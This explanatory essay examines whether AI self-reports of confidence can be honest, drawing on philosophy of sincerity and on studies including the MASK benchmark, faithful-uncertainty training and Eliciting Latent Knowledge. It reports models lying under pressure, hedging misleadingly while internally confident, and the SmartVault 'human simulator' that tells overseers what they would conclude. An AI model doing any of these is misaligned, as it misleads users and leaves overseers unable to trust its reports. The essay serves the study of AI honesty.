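A seminar handout from MIT (2015) suggests the opposite lesson, that ordinary self-knowledge may need no privileged method, because George seems as aware of his own mind as a normal person while relying only on evidence that anyone could have. Kind (2003) argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George might have self-knowledge without introspective awareness.

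George is a useful comparison for chatbots. A language model learns from text by people who say "I think" and "I'm not sure" for good reasons, and it could learn to use these phrases in the right places whatever is happening inside it. Lindsey gives this as one reason to suspect that models make up claims about their mental states. If we can't tell whether George is self-blind by talking to him, we can't tell whether a model is either. Someone who holds the demanding view of honesty therefore needs evidence beyond transcripts about how the model produces its reports.

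### If a device could show what a speaker believes

Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, approaches honesty from the listener's side. He begins with the ancient philosopher Plotinus, who imagined souls in heaven that know one another's thoughts directly and don't need to speak. Moran thinks that valuing sincerity only because it makes words a reliable sign of beliefs overlooks what speakers do when they tell someone something. If that were sincerity's only value, a device that displayed people's beliefs would be better than conversation, since it would remove the risk of lies.

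Suppose a walker sees a local farmer avoid a bridge and infers that he believes it's unsafe. She must then judge how strong this evidence is. If the farmer instead tells her that the bridge is unsafe, he offers his word as a reason to believe it. In Moran's account, he also becomes responsible for explaining what he means and justifying it if she asks. He vouches only for that claim, not for everything else she might infer from his behaviour.

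Moran makes the same point about apologies. Someone's face may make it obvious that she is sorry, perhaps more obvious than words could, but the person she has hurt may still want an apology. By apologising, she acknowledges her remorse to him.

Sincerity provides less than the device would in one respect, because a sincere speaker says what she takes herself to believe, and she can be wrong about that. But Moran concedes that if people were typically mistaken about their own beliefs, sincerity might be worthless, and the practice of telling people things probably wouldn't exist. His account therefore depends on speakers usually being right about their own beliefs, which we can't assume of language models.

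Not every assertion involves vouching. Moran describes a student who gives an examiner the lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War without being persuaded by it. The examiner wants to know whether the student understood the lectures, not what the student believes. Some of what chatbots write may be more like this exam answer than like the farmer's warning. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the chatbot to vouch for its answer.

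A probe is a crude version of the device. On Moran's view, even a perfect probe would only give the user evidence about the model's state, and nobody would have vouched for the answer. A self-report may not do any better. A model can explain and defend its answer when a user asks, which is part of what Moran means by vouching, but he also says the speaker must be conscious of what she is doing and take responsibility for it. If only a person can do that, no model vouches for anything, however well it knows its own states, and self-reports are as deficient as relayed scores. The company that runs the chatbot could take responsibility instead, but it could do the same for a probe's output. Moran's argument therefore supports self-reports over other predictions only if models can be responsible speakers.

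### An advantage over outsiders

AI research has a more measurable version of the demand for inside knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) asks whether it makes sense to call an AI honest about its own thoughts, and requires its self-reports to have some grounding in its internal workings. The definition by Song and colleagues requires the AI to have an advantage over any outsider who has no special knowledge of the situation and uses no more computation, but it doesn't require perfect reliability.

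They proposed this definition in response to Comşa and Shanahan's looser one, which requires only an accurate report with the right causal link to the state. They argue that the looser definition would count the man who reads his own temperature off a thermometer as introspecting. In their view, introspection is worth having because it would let people do without external evaluators, and a self-report with no advantage over outsiders is in practice no different from using one.

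Their experiments also concern temperature, but here it is a setting that controls how much randomness a language model uses in choosing each piece of text. At 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Comşa and Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging how creative the sentence sounded.

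In the first experiment, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported high temperatures more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

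The second experiment tested whether models judge their own temperature more accurately than outsiders do. Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared each model's judgement of its own temperature, made just after writing, with judgements by models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. These outside judges were either another copy of the model that wrote the sentence or a different model. The models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than the different models, and none of the judgements were more accurate than chance.

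These results show that a model can appear to describe its own state while only describing its text. They are weaker evidence that models lack privileged access, because self-reports and outsiders' judgments were both at chance, which doesn't show how they would compare on a question that outsiders can answer fairly well. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because it takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has no direct reading of it. A model could in principle infer a high temperature from words in its sentence that it had rated as unlikely, but that is harder than reporting a state that is already part of its computation, as confidence may be. The four models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

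The definition by Song and colleagues is a sensible test of whether self-reports are useful, but it works less well as a test of honesty. Suppose someone invents a scanner that lets others learn people's beliefs as easily and reliably as people know their own. If the definition applied to people, they would no longer count as introspecting, but they wouldn't be any less honest. Conversely, the man who studies his own taste in films has evidence that outsiders can't get as easily, but Marcus and Schwenkler deny that it lets him speak honestly about his childhood. So an advantage over outsiders seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

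### Honest people who infer what they believe

Many philosophers think people know their own attitudes through evidence, much as they know other people's. Gilbert Ryle is often credited with the view that people infer what they believe from their own behaviour. Peter Carruthers also holds that people interpret themselves, and says they are usually better at it than observers because they have much more evidence. If either is right, and honesty requires self-knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence, nobody has ever made an honest assertion. It seems more reasonable to give up the requirement than to accept that conclusion.

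Marcus and Schwenkler would reverse the argument and say that because people do speak honestly, these theories must be incomplete. There are also independent reasons to doubt Ryle's version. Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, objects that people can know what they believe even when the belief has made no relevant difference to their behaviour. This objection is weaker against Carruthers, because his theory also counts private thoughts and feelings as evidence.

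A defender of an evidence-based theory could also reply that the man in the therapist's office has the wrong kind of evidence. Perhaps honest speakers can tell what they believe by what seems true to them, and it doesn't seem true to him that his childhood was unhappy. Marcus and Schwenkler answer with the example of a philosopher who is convinced by her own proof that free will is compatible with determinism. The conclusion may still seem false to her when she hasn't gone through the proof recently, but she isn't being dishonest when she asserts it. They add that if evidence is enough for self-knowledge, it is arbitrary to accept evidence from how things seem and reject the therapist's evidence.

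Even Evans's observation doesn't clearly support them. Alex Byrne treats looking to the world as a reliable way of forming beliefs about one's own beliefs, which makes it another evidence-based method in the broad sense. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises the further problem that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. A model has the same problem if it works through a question again before stating its confidence, because its report may be accurate about the state it ends up in but not about the state that produced the draft.

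Gertler's later paper *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) gives what seems to be the best reply to the demand for knowledge without evidence. In its example, two jurors each learn, from the same kind of introspective evidence, that they believe the defendant is guilty. Both then realise the case against him is weak. The first juror's belief disappears at once. The second's persists, and he has to get rid of it indirectly, by repeatedly picturing the defendant asleep at home during the crime. Only the first can revise the belief directly in response to reasons, although both learned of it in the same way. Gertler argues that this direct responsiveness is what lets people avow their beliefs and answer for them.

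If she is right, Marcus and Schwenkler have identified a real fault in the man with the repressed belief but misdescribed it. He can't speak from the belief because it is cut off from his reasoning, and learning about it in some other way wouldn't reconnect it. The corresponding test for a model is whether good counterevidence would change both its answer and its stated confidence. Researchers can run this test without first deciding whether the model has non-empirical self-knowledge.

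### Speakers who are wrong about themselves

The demanding view must also account for sincere mistakes about one's own mind. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) gives two examples. Michael thinks he likes cherries but doesn't, and says "Cherries, yummy" when someone asks. Sara thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream but actually likes it. She wants to get into an ice cream factory to sabotage it, and the guards admit only people who love vanilla, so she tells them it's yummy. Many people would call Michael sincere and Sara insincere, even though only Sara's words match her actual taste.

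Eriksson attributes to D. H. Mellor and others the view that sincere speakers say what they believe they believe. This view gives the expected verdict on both Michael and Sara. It also makes sincerity compatible with poor self-knowledge, so a model that is wrong about its own confidence could be perfectly sincere. Self-knowledge would then affect whether the listener forms a true belief about the speaker, but not whether the speaker was honest.

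Eriksson thinks that sincerity as a virtue may require more, including some justification for what one expresses. His example is a man who has repeatedly promised his wife to stop having affairs and failed every time. He may really think he intends to stop, but he should know better by now. A model that keeps saying "I'm 90% sure" and is right half the time is in a similar position, at least if it has access to its record. If so, past accuracy matters to honesty after all, and an outsider can supply a record of it.

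No account of sincerity has won general agreement. Chan and Kahane (2011) argue in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* that there are persuasive counterexamples to the simple account, on which speakers are insincere when they don't believe what they say. They also find counterexamples to its main replacements, including the one based on what speakers believe they believe. Eriksson doubts that there is a single correct account and suggests that different ones suit different purposes. Philosophers don't agree that honesty simply means first-hand self-knowledge even for people, so it is risky to base a requirement for AI systems on that claim.

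### What the view implies for the four arrangements

A model's self-report can meet Marcus and Schwenkler's standard without the model looking inward, if it reports "I'm 60% sure" because considering who won the Rosenblatt Award leaves it 60% sure. But if the model has learned to attach "60%" to questions about obscure prizes while its actual confidence is quite different, it is like the speaker who conforms to the rule by luck, or doesn't conform at all.

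The relayed score differs from the therapist's case because the therapist tells the man about his belief, whereas the outside predictor gives the model evidence about how likely its answer is to be right. A quiz contestant who hears from a reliable friend that her answer has a 60% chance of being right can become 60% sure and honestly say so. A model could do the same if the number in its prompt changed its confidence and not just its words. Otherwise, "I'm 60% sure" would misreport its confidence. In either case, the model could honestly say, "An outside check gives this answer a 60% chance."

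The difference can matter to a user even when the score is well calibrated. In a passage quoted by Winokur (2022), Shoemaker points out that people who work together tell each other their beliefs partly so that each can predict what the other will do. Suppose an agent booking a trip relays a score of 60% for the date of a conference but treats the date as settled and buys a non-refundable ticket. The user can judge from the score how likely the date is to be right, but has little reason to expect the purchase.

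Probes and outside predictors that only produce a number for a filter make no first-person claims, so the demand for self-knowledge doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to the message the user sees. If the software replaces a withheld draft with "I don't know", it attributes to the model a statement the model didn't make. That statement is true whenever the draft is wrong, because nobody can know something false. But if the model was confident in its wrong answer, the statement suggests a doubt it didn't have. "This answer did not pass a reliability check" would avoid the problem.

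## The case that honesty requires only a match between words and internal state

On the permissive view of honesty, a model whose words match its internal state can be honest even if it has no special way of knowing that state, and even if another program helps it choose its words.

One version of the view requires only that a model's words agree with its internal state, so a model that ends every answer with "I'm certain" would be honest whenever it happened to be certain. The other version requires the words to depend on that state, so that if the model had been less certain, it would have said so. Dependence is the better requirement because it explains why the man with the repressed belief wasn't honest. He would have called his childhood unhappy whatever he believed. This explanation doesn't rely on Marcus and Schwenkler's claim that honest speakers follow a rule about their own beliefs.

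### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the agreement version into a test. (MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.) They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it as true. They wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them private, to check whether developers were tuning models to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

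The test first puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would serve some goal, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral setting, adding two related questions as a further check if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise the model counts as having no belief on that point and so can't lie about it. A separate language model extracts the value given in each response, and ordinary software compares the values. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the procedure's 86.4% of the time.

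The honesty score does not depend on whether a statement is true. If a model believes the poverty rate was 14% when it was actually 11.4%, it is honest but inaccurate when it says 14% under pressure. If it says 11.4%, it has lied, even though its statement is true.

These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of all examples. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

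| Model | Explicitly honest | Lied | Belief was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 23.0 |

Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the examples. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the prompts and GPT-4o on 63.0%. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

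The official honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so the tiny Llama model ranks as the most honest in the table, with 86.9. It rarely lies because it rarely has a stable belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the cases where a model had no belief, and the link between computation and dishonesty weakened but didn't disappear. Evasion also raises the score. In their LessWrong announcement, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the team accepts that a model that evaded every question would get 0% for lying, and says the test doesn't measure lies of omission.

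Newer models score much higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73.4. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walkthrough of an Anthropic system card, reports 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gain may come from the test's age. According to Scale Labs, which helped build it, the prompt writers worked adversarially against a list of older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prompts that exploit those models' weaknesses may put little pressure on later models.

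The procedure doesn't require the model to know what it believes. The researchers observe how it answers in two settings, so a self-blind model could get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues did ask GPT-4o about its own lies, but only to check the benchmark. After each pressured response, they took the model out of its role and asked about what it had just said. Its reports agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. The model could produce such reports without introspection, by rereading its statement and comparing it with the answer it would now give.

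MASK counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts the model's belief. A model that slightly favors one answer but states it as certain passes, because the statement and the belief have the same content.

### Matching the degree of confidence

Yona and colleagues want the match to extend to degrees of confidence, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. They take a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim to be the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict it. Against this they set the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone. ("It was certainly her" is more decisive than "it may have been her".) In practice, another language model estimates the decisiveness. For a response that makes $L$ claims, the score is

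$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}_l - \mathrm{conf}_l\bigr|$$

Suppose a model names a prizewinner and her university, stating both with a decisiveness of 0.9. It repeats the name in 90 of 100 samples but the university in only 40. The gaps are 0 and 0.5, so $F$ is 0.75, regardless of whether either claim is true.

A model that always sounds certain, and usually is, would get a high average $F$ without adjusting its words to its confidence. Researchers therefore average the score evenly across levels of confidence. A model that always has a decisiveness of 1 then scores 0.5, because its $F$ at each level equals its confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, any strategy that ignores the model's confidence scores 0.5, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

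That baseline is too low for a model that hedges uniformly. If a model gives every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, its average gap is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. It would beat most leading models, although Yona and colleagues rightly say that uniform hedging gives the user no information. A score in the 0.7s is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless a plot also shows that the model's words become more decisive as its confidence rises.

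In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) measure how faithfully models express uncertainty and train small open models to do it better. On a refined version of the averaged score, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 over ten sets of questions, even with a prompt designed to bring out faithful hedging. During training, a model answers each question several times and puts a confidence number on every sentence. It earns a reward when these numbers match how consistently it makes each claim across its other answers. It also earns rewards for correct answers and for calibration, so that faithfulness doesn't come at their expense. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and among its better answers, those with accurate predictions count for more in training.

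Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra weight for accurate self-prediction, the same training produced scores of 0.77 and 0.51, respectively. The models trained on only 2,000 trivia questions, but they also improved in mathematics and science. Their stated confidence also tracked their measured consistency across the full range, which could not happen if they hedged every answer equally.

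Numbers are awkward in conversation, so Liu and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite the answers with suitable hedges. The scores barely changed, at 0.82 and 0.83. Under the permissive view, the answers can still be honest when one model supplies the confidence and another chooses the words, provided that the final wording matches the first model's internal state.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a similar rewriting system that accepts several kinds of confidence signal, including word probabilities. Whether the rewritten answer is faithful depends more on the signal than on who does the writing. The answer can be faithful if the signal measures the model's own confidence, but if the signal is an outside prediction of correctness, the answer only relays that prediction in words.

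### Which routes count

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a definition of introspection that fits the dependence version. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They don't require the process to be immediate or closed to outsiders.

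One of their examples fails the definition. They asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini said it had brainstormed, pictured the savanna and read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't read anything aloud, and it was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work. They do accept a model's correct judgement of its own temperature setting as meeting the definition, because the setting affects the text and the model reasons from the text.

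They also say that a model could estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and reporting how far the answers agree. This would count as introspection even if the model used ordinary software to compare the answers and the user saw none of the process. So a model that answered a question about the Rosenblatt Award 100 times, and then said "I'm 95% sure", would meet the definition.

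Now suppose an outside program runs the samples and puts "95%" in the model's prompt. The model's state still determines the samples, which determine the number, which determines the words. This case is harder for Comșa and Shanahan, because they want the report to rest on the model's internal activity when it makes the report. They also mostly limit themselves to single responses, since a different model could take over a conversation halfway through and speak as if it had written the earlier turns. But for honesty the result seems the same. If the model's answers had varied more between names, the number would have been lower, and the model would have reported the lower number to the user. An outside prediction of correctness need not change in this way. On the permissive view, then, a relayed measurement of confidence can be an honest self-report, but a relayed prediction of correctness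 can be one only if it changes the model's own confidence.

Critics think such definitions set too low a standard for introspection. Song and colleagues use their thermometer case to argue this, and Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that "lightweight" accounts of introspection leave out what is essential to it. Both may be right about introspection. But the man with the thermometer isn't being dishonest when he says he has a fever, so someone who cares about honesty can accept the criticism and still use the causal link as the standard for honesty.

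### When 95% is faithful and 60% is accurate

Suppose the model names the same winner in 95 of 100 samples, but its answers about obscure prizes are right only 60% of the time. An outside predictor has learned this and gives the answer a 60% chance of being right. The model can say either "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm 95% sure".

Consider a model whose internal confidence in an answer is 95%, when the answer is only 60% likely to be right. If the model says 60%, its faithfulness score is $1 - |0.60 - 0.95| = 0.65$. If it says 95%, it gets a perfect 1, but the user is worse off. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The expected score is 0.24 if the model says 60% and 0.36 if it says 95%. If a user gains 1 point by relying on a right answer and loses 3 by relying on a wrong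 one, she should rely only on answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. She would therefore rely on this answer if told 95%, losing 0.6 points on average, but would ignore it and lose nothing if told 60%.

Better calibration would reduce such conflicts but wouldn't remove them. Suppose the model has given 1,000 answers with 95% confidence. It got 30 of the 50 answers about obscure prizes right, and 920 of the other 950. It was right 950 times in total, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, but 95% badly overstates its accuracy on the prize questions, which was 60%.

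Yona and colleagues would call the wrong answers "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. That is fair to a model that can consult only its own state, but here the better number is available. Yona and colleagues compare a trustworthy model to a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis, but has seen records showing that 40% of her similar diagnoses were wrong, should tell the patient more than how sure she feels.

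The standards that developers set for their own models don't clearly settle the case. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and also transparent about its own confidence. Here calibration favours 60% and transparency favours 95%. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty. The first version, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't include the model's internal state. To apply it, a model would need an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, which the outside predictor supplies.

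One solution is for the model to treat the score as evidence. Like the quiz contestant with a reliable friend, it could become 60% sure, and then "I'm 60% sure" would be both accurate and honest. But repeated sampling might not detect the change. A contestant who wants to win will give the most likely name every time, even if she is only 60% sure of it. The model could likewise lower its confidence to 60% and still name the same person in 95 of 100 samples. Its faithfulness score would stay at 0.65 even though it was now reporting its confidence correctly. Researchers would have to look for the change in its other behavior, such as whether it now checked the name before putting it in an obituary.

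The model could also explain where the number comes from by saying, "I'd give this name almost every time I was asked, but a check on similar answers suggests a 60% chance that it's right." This seems the best reply. It doesn't misrepresent the model's state or the evidence, and it doesn't require the model to change its mind. Yet it would also score about 0.65, because a sensible reader would give the name a 60% chance of being right and the model repeats it 95% of the time. The formula measures how likely the wording makes the answer seem, so it can't credit a speaker for distinguishing how sure she is from how reliable she is. The permissive view doesn't have to share this fault.

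### Whether repetition measures belief

The contestant's case raises a wider doubt about using repetition to measure confidence. How often a model repeats an answer depends partly on its temperature, which an operator can change without teaching the model anything. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives one name a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Treating each name as a single choice, the probability of the first name at temperature $T$ is

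$$P_T = \frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

If a model choosing between two answers gives one of them 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will give that answer 69% of the time at 0.5 and 95% of the time at about 0.14. The same model could look 60% or 95% confident, depending on the temperature. Researchers can agree on a standard temperature, but they then need a reason to think that how often the model repeats an answer at that temperature reflects what it believes.

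Other measures of a model's confidence give different results from repetition. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that reason at length before they answer, and estimated the confidence behind each step in three ways. They resampled the step ten times, restarting the model from the previous step, and checked how often it wrote something consistent with the original. They also measured how strongly the model's word probabilities favoured a few continuations, and combined word probabilities with the model's hidden states. Over whole chains of reasoning, the decisiveness of the language had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the word-probability measure but only 0.10 with resampling.

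Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty for their words to express. This is a more serious problem for the permissive view than a low score, because if a model has no internal state that counts as its confidence, nothing determines whether its words match. The evidence doesn't establish this, since long reasoning is a hard case, where a model can reword a step or reach the same answer by a different route without doubting the answer. Some of the gap between the measures also arises because the researchers had to rescale the word-probability measure to fit between 0 and 1, though that wouldn't explain such different correlations. But a study that relies on resampling alone, as Liu and colleagues' does, shows that a model's words match its tendency to repeat itself, and calling this tendency belief requires a further argument.

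MASK measures belief somewhat better, since for yes-or-no facts it also checks the model's answers to related questions. A similar test for degrees of confidence could check whether a model that says it is 60% sure also declines bets that are worth taking only at 75% or above, and whether it looks things up more often than when it says it is 95% sure. Agreement across such choices would be better evidence of a real internal state than repetition, though it would still come from observing the model from outside.

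### Learning to sound unsure

A model can also learn to hedge without sensing anything. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of its language fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, by the measure that used hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its averaged faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The training had taught it to hesitate and correct itself on the page while its measured confidence stayed high. (Someone could object that hesitation in the course of reasoning is not an assertion to anyone. A user who reads it as a sign of doubt is still misled.)

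Models may use hedges consistently but not as people do. If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, a user who knew this could work out how confident it was. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They averaged each model's measured confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, for questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from other sets.

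Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. They also tried a prompt telling models that they have privileged access to their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such prompts make hedging more faithful by human standards, but here the confidence levels behind different hedges moved closer together. The prompt seems to have changed the models' wording more than what that wording depended on.

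Yona and colleagues give the example that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Its words would match its internal state most of the time, because models are usually less certain about rare things. But it would also hedge about an obscure prize even when its confidence was high. This is another reason to require that a model's words depend on its internal state, and Yona and colleagues accordingly call for tests that change that state and check whether the words change too.

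Liu and colleagues' results count against the simplest rules, such as one about rare names in trivia questions, which wouldn't help with mathematics. But their models could have learned a subtler way to recognize questions that cause wavering, and an outside predictor could learn it too.

Training on fixed examples has another weakness. Suppose a developer finds that a model names the same Rosenblatt winner in only 30 of 100 samples, and writes a training example in which it says "I'm not sure." Other training may teach the model the answer before it sees this example, which would then teach it to express doubt it doesn't have. Similarly, a confident example about something the model has since forgotten would teach it to express confidence it doesn't have. The right level of uncertainty changes as the model changes, but the examples stay fixed. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping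 paradox.

Liu and colleagues' method largely avoids this during training because it measures consistency from the model's current answers. But a developer who later updated the model's knowledge would have to check whether its words still matched its internal state. A model that had learned to express its current state should adapt without retraining, whereas one that had memorised which topics call for a hedge would need new training. Measuring faithfulness again after an update, without retraining the hedges, would therefore be a good test of which the model had learned.

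### Whose "I don't know"?

If a model is 95% confident in a draft answer but a filter withholds it and shows "I don't know" instead, the words don't match the model's state. But they may match the state of the whole chatbot, which consists of the model, the filter and the software that joins them. The user talks to the chatbot and has no reason to care which part of it is uncertain.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he reads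 in it without further thought. Comșa and Shanahan cite *The Extended Mind* when they concede that the line between internal and external is blurred even for humans.

J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard consider what this means for self-knowledge in *Extended Self-Knowledge* (2018). If some of Otto's beliefs are in a notebook, he finds out what he believes by reading it, and anyone else can find out the same way. That is hard to reconcile with the traditional idea that people have a special way of knowing their own beliefs. The permissive view can easily accept this result. Otto is honest when he tells a friend the address, because what he says depends on what is in the notebook.

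A filter whose score the model never receives differs from Otto's notebook, which Otto reads and acts on. If the model then writes the next message or books a ticket, it will act on the name it was confident about. The filter's doubt belongs to the chatbot as a whole only if it affects what the whole chatbot does.

Researchers could test this the way MASK tests beliefs. Suppose a user asks who won the award and the chatbot replies, "I don't know." The user then rephrases the question, asks for the winner's biography, or asks for a letter of congratulation. If the chatbot declines to name anyone, or offers the name only as a guess, it is behaving like something that doesn't know, and its first reply was honest at the level of the whole system. If the letter confidently names a winner, the filter blocked only one sentence, and the system is still committed to the answer. Putting the score in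 the model's prompt, where the model can use it in all its later responses, would bring the chatbot closer to Otto.

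## What eliciting latent knowledge requires

In every example so far, somebody could find out whether the model was right. The winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award is on record, so a grader can check the model's answer against it. But people will also want to ask AI systems about things they can't check, such as whether a plan too complicated for any human to follow would do what it appears to do. The system may still represent the answer internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train a system to report such answers, and explained why the obvious method might fail.

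### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can coordinate them. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

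The video can look fine when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people watching would approve those actions. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want the diamond's safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful search finds ways around them.

They note that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering. If it didn't represent what had happened to the camera, it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. So they consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answered correctly in scenes people couldn't judge.

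This training could produce two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's variable for the diamond has a few values, such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of the human's categories they fall in. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and reports that.

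| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy theft in view of the camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| A theft hidden by undetectable tampering | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only scenes like the first two, where both reporters are always right. They therefore have the same training loss, so training gives the direct translator no advantage. If the people who label the scenes are sometimes fooled, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

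Christiano and colleagues test training methods by imagining a contest between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a plausible case in which it would fail. One such case defeats a method, even if it is unlikely. The SmartVault example therefore shows that this training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### What a good record leaves open

An outside predictor trained on graded answers is in a similar position to the reporter. It may have learned to estimate whether an answer is right or whether the grader will mark it right, which are the same wherever the grader is reliable. If the predictor does as well as a model's self-reports on SimpleQA, that is good evidence about how the two compare on similar factual questions, such as who won an obscure prize. It is no evidence about questions that would fool every available grader, because the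 graded data can't include correct labels for them.

The parallel is not exact, because a correctness prediction is about the model's answer, while the reporter is supposed to describe the world. This difference matters little for yes-or-no questions. If "Yes, the diamond is there" has a 5% chance of being right, the diamond is almost certainly gone. But when a question has many possible answers, a low score indicates that the model's answer is probably wrong without identifying the right one.

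An outsider might also work out the truth without looking inside the original predictor. In the SmartVault, the sequence of actions is available to everyone, but people can't follow it. A separate AI could perhaps simulate the actions and discover the theft. But people couldn't check its conclusion either, so they would have to elicit latent knowledge from that AI instead.

Self-reports have the same weakness if they come from the same training. Suppose graders consistently accept a popular misconception, and developers reward a chatbot when its stated confidence matches their verdicts. Even if the chatbot represents the misconception as false, it will get the most reward by saying it is 95% sure the misconception is true. Its stated confidence would then match the graders' verdict, even if it had perfect access to its own beliefs. The reporter in the SmartVault already shares the predictor's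 internal computation, so privileged access isn't enough.

### When rewarding the truth produces honesty

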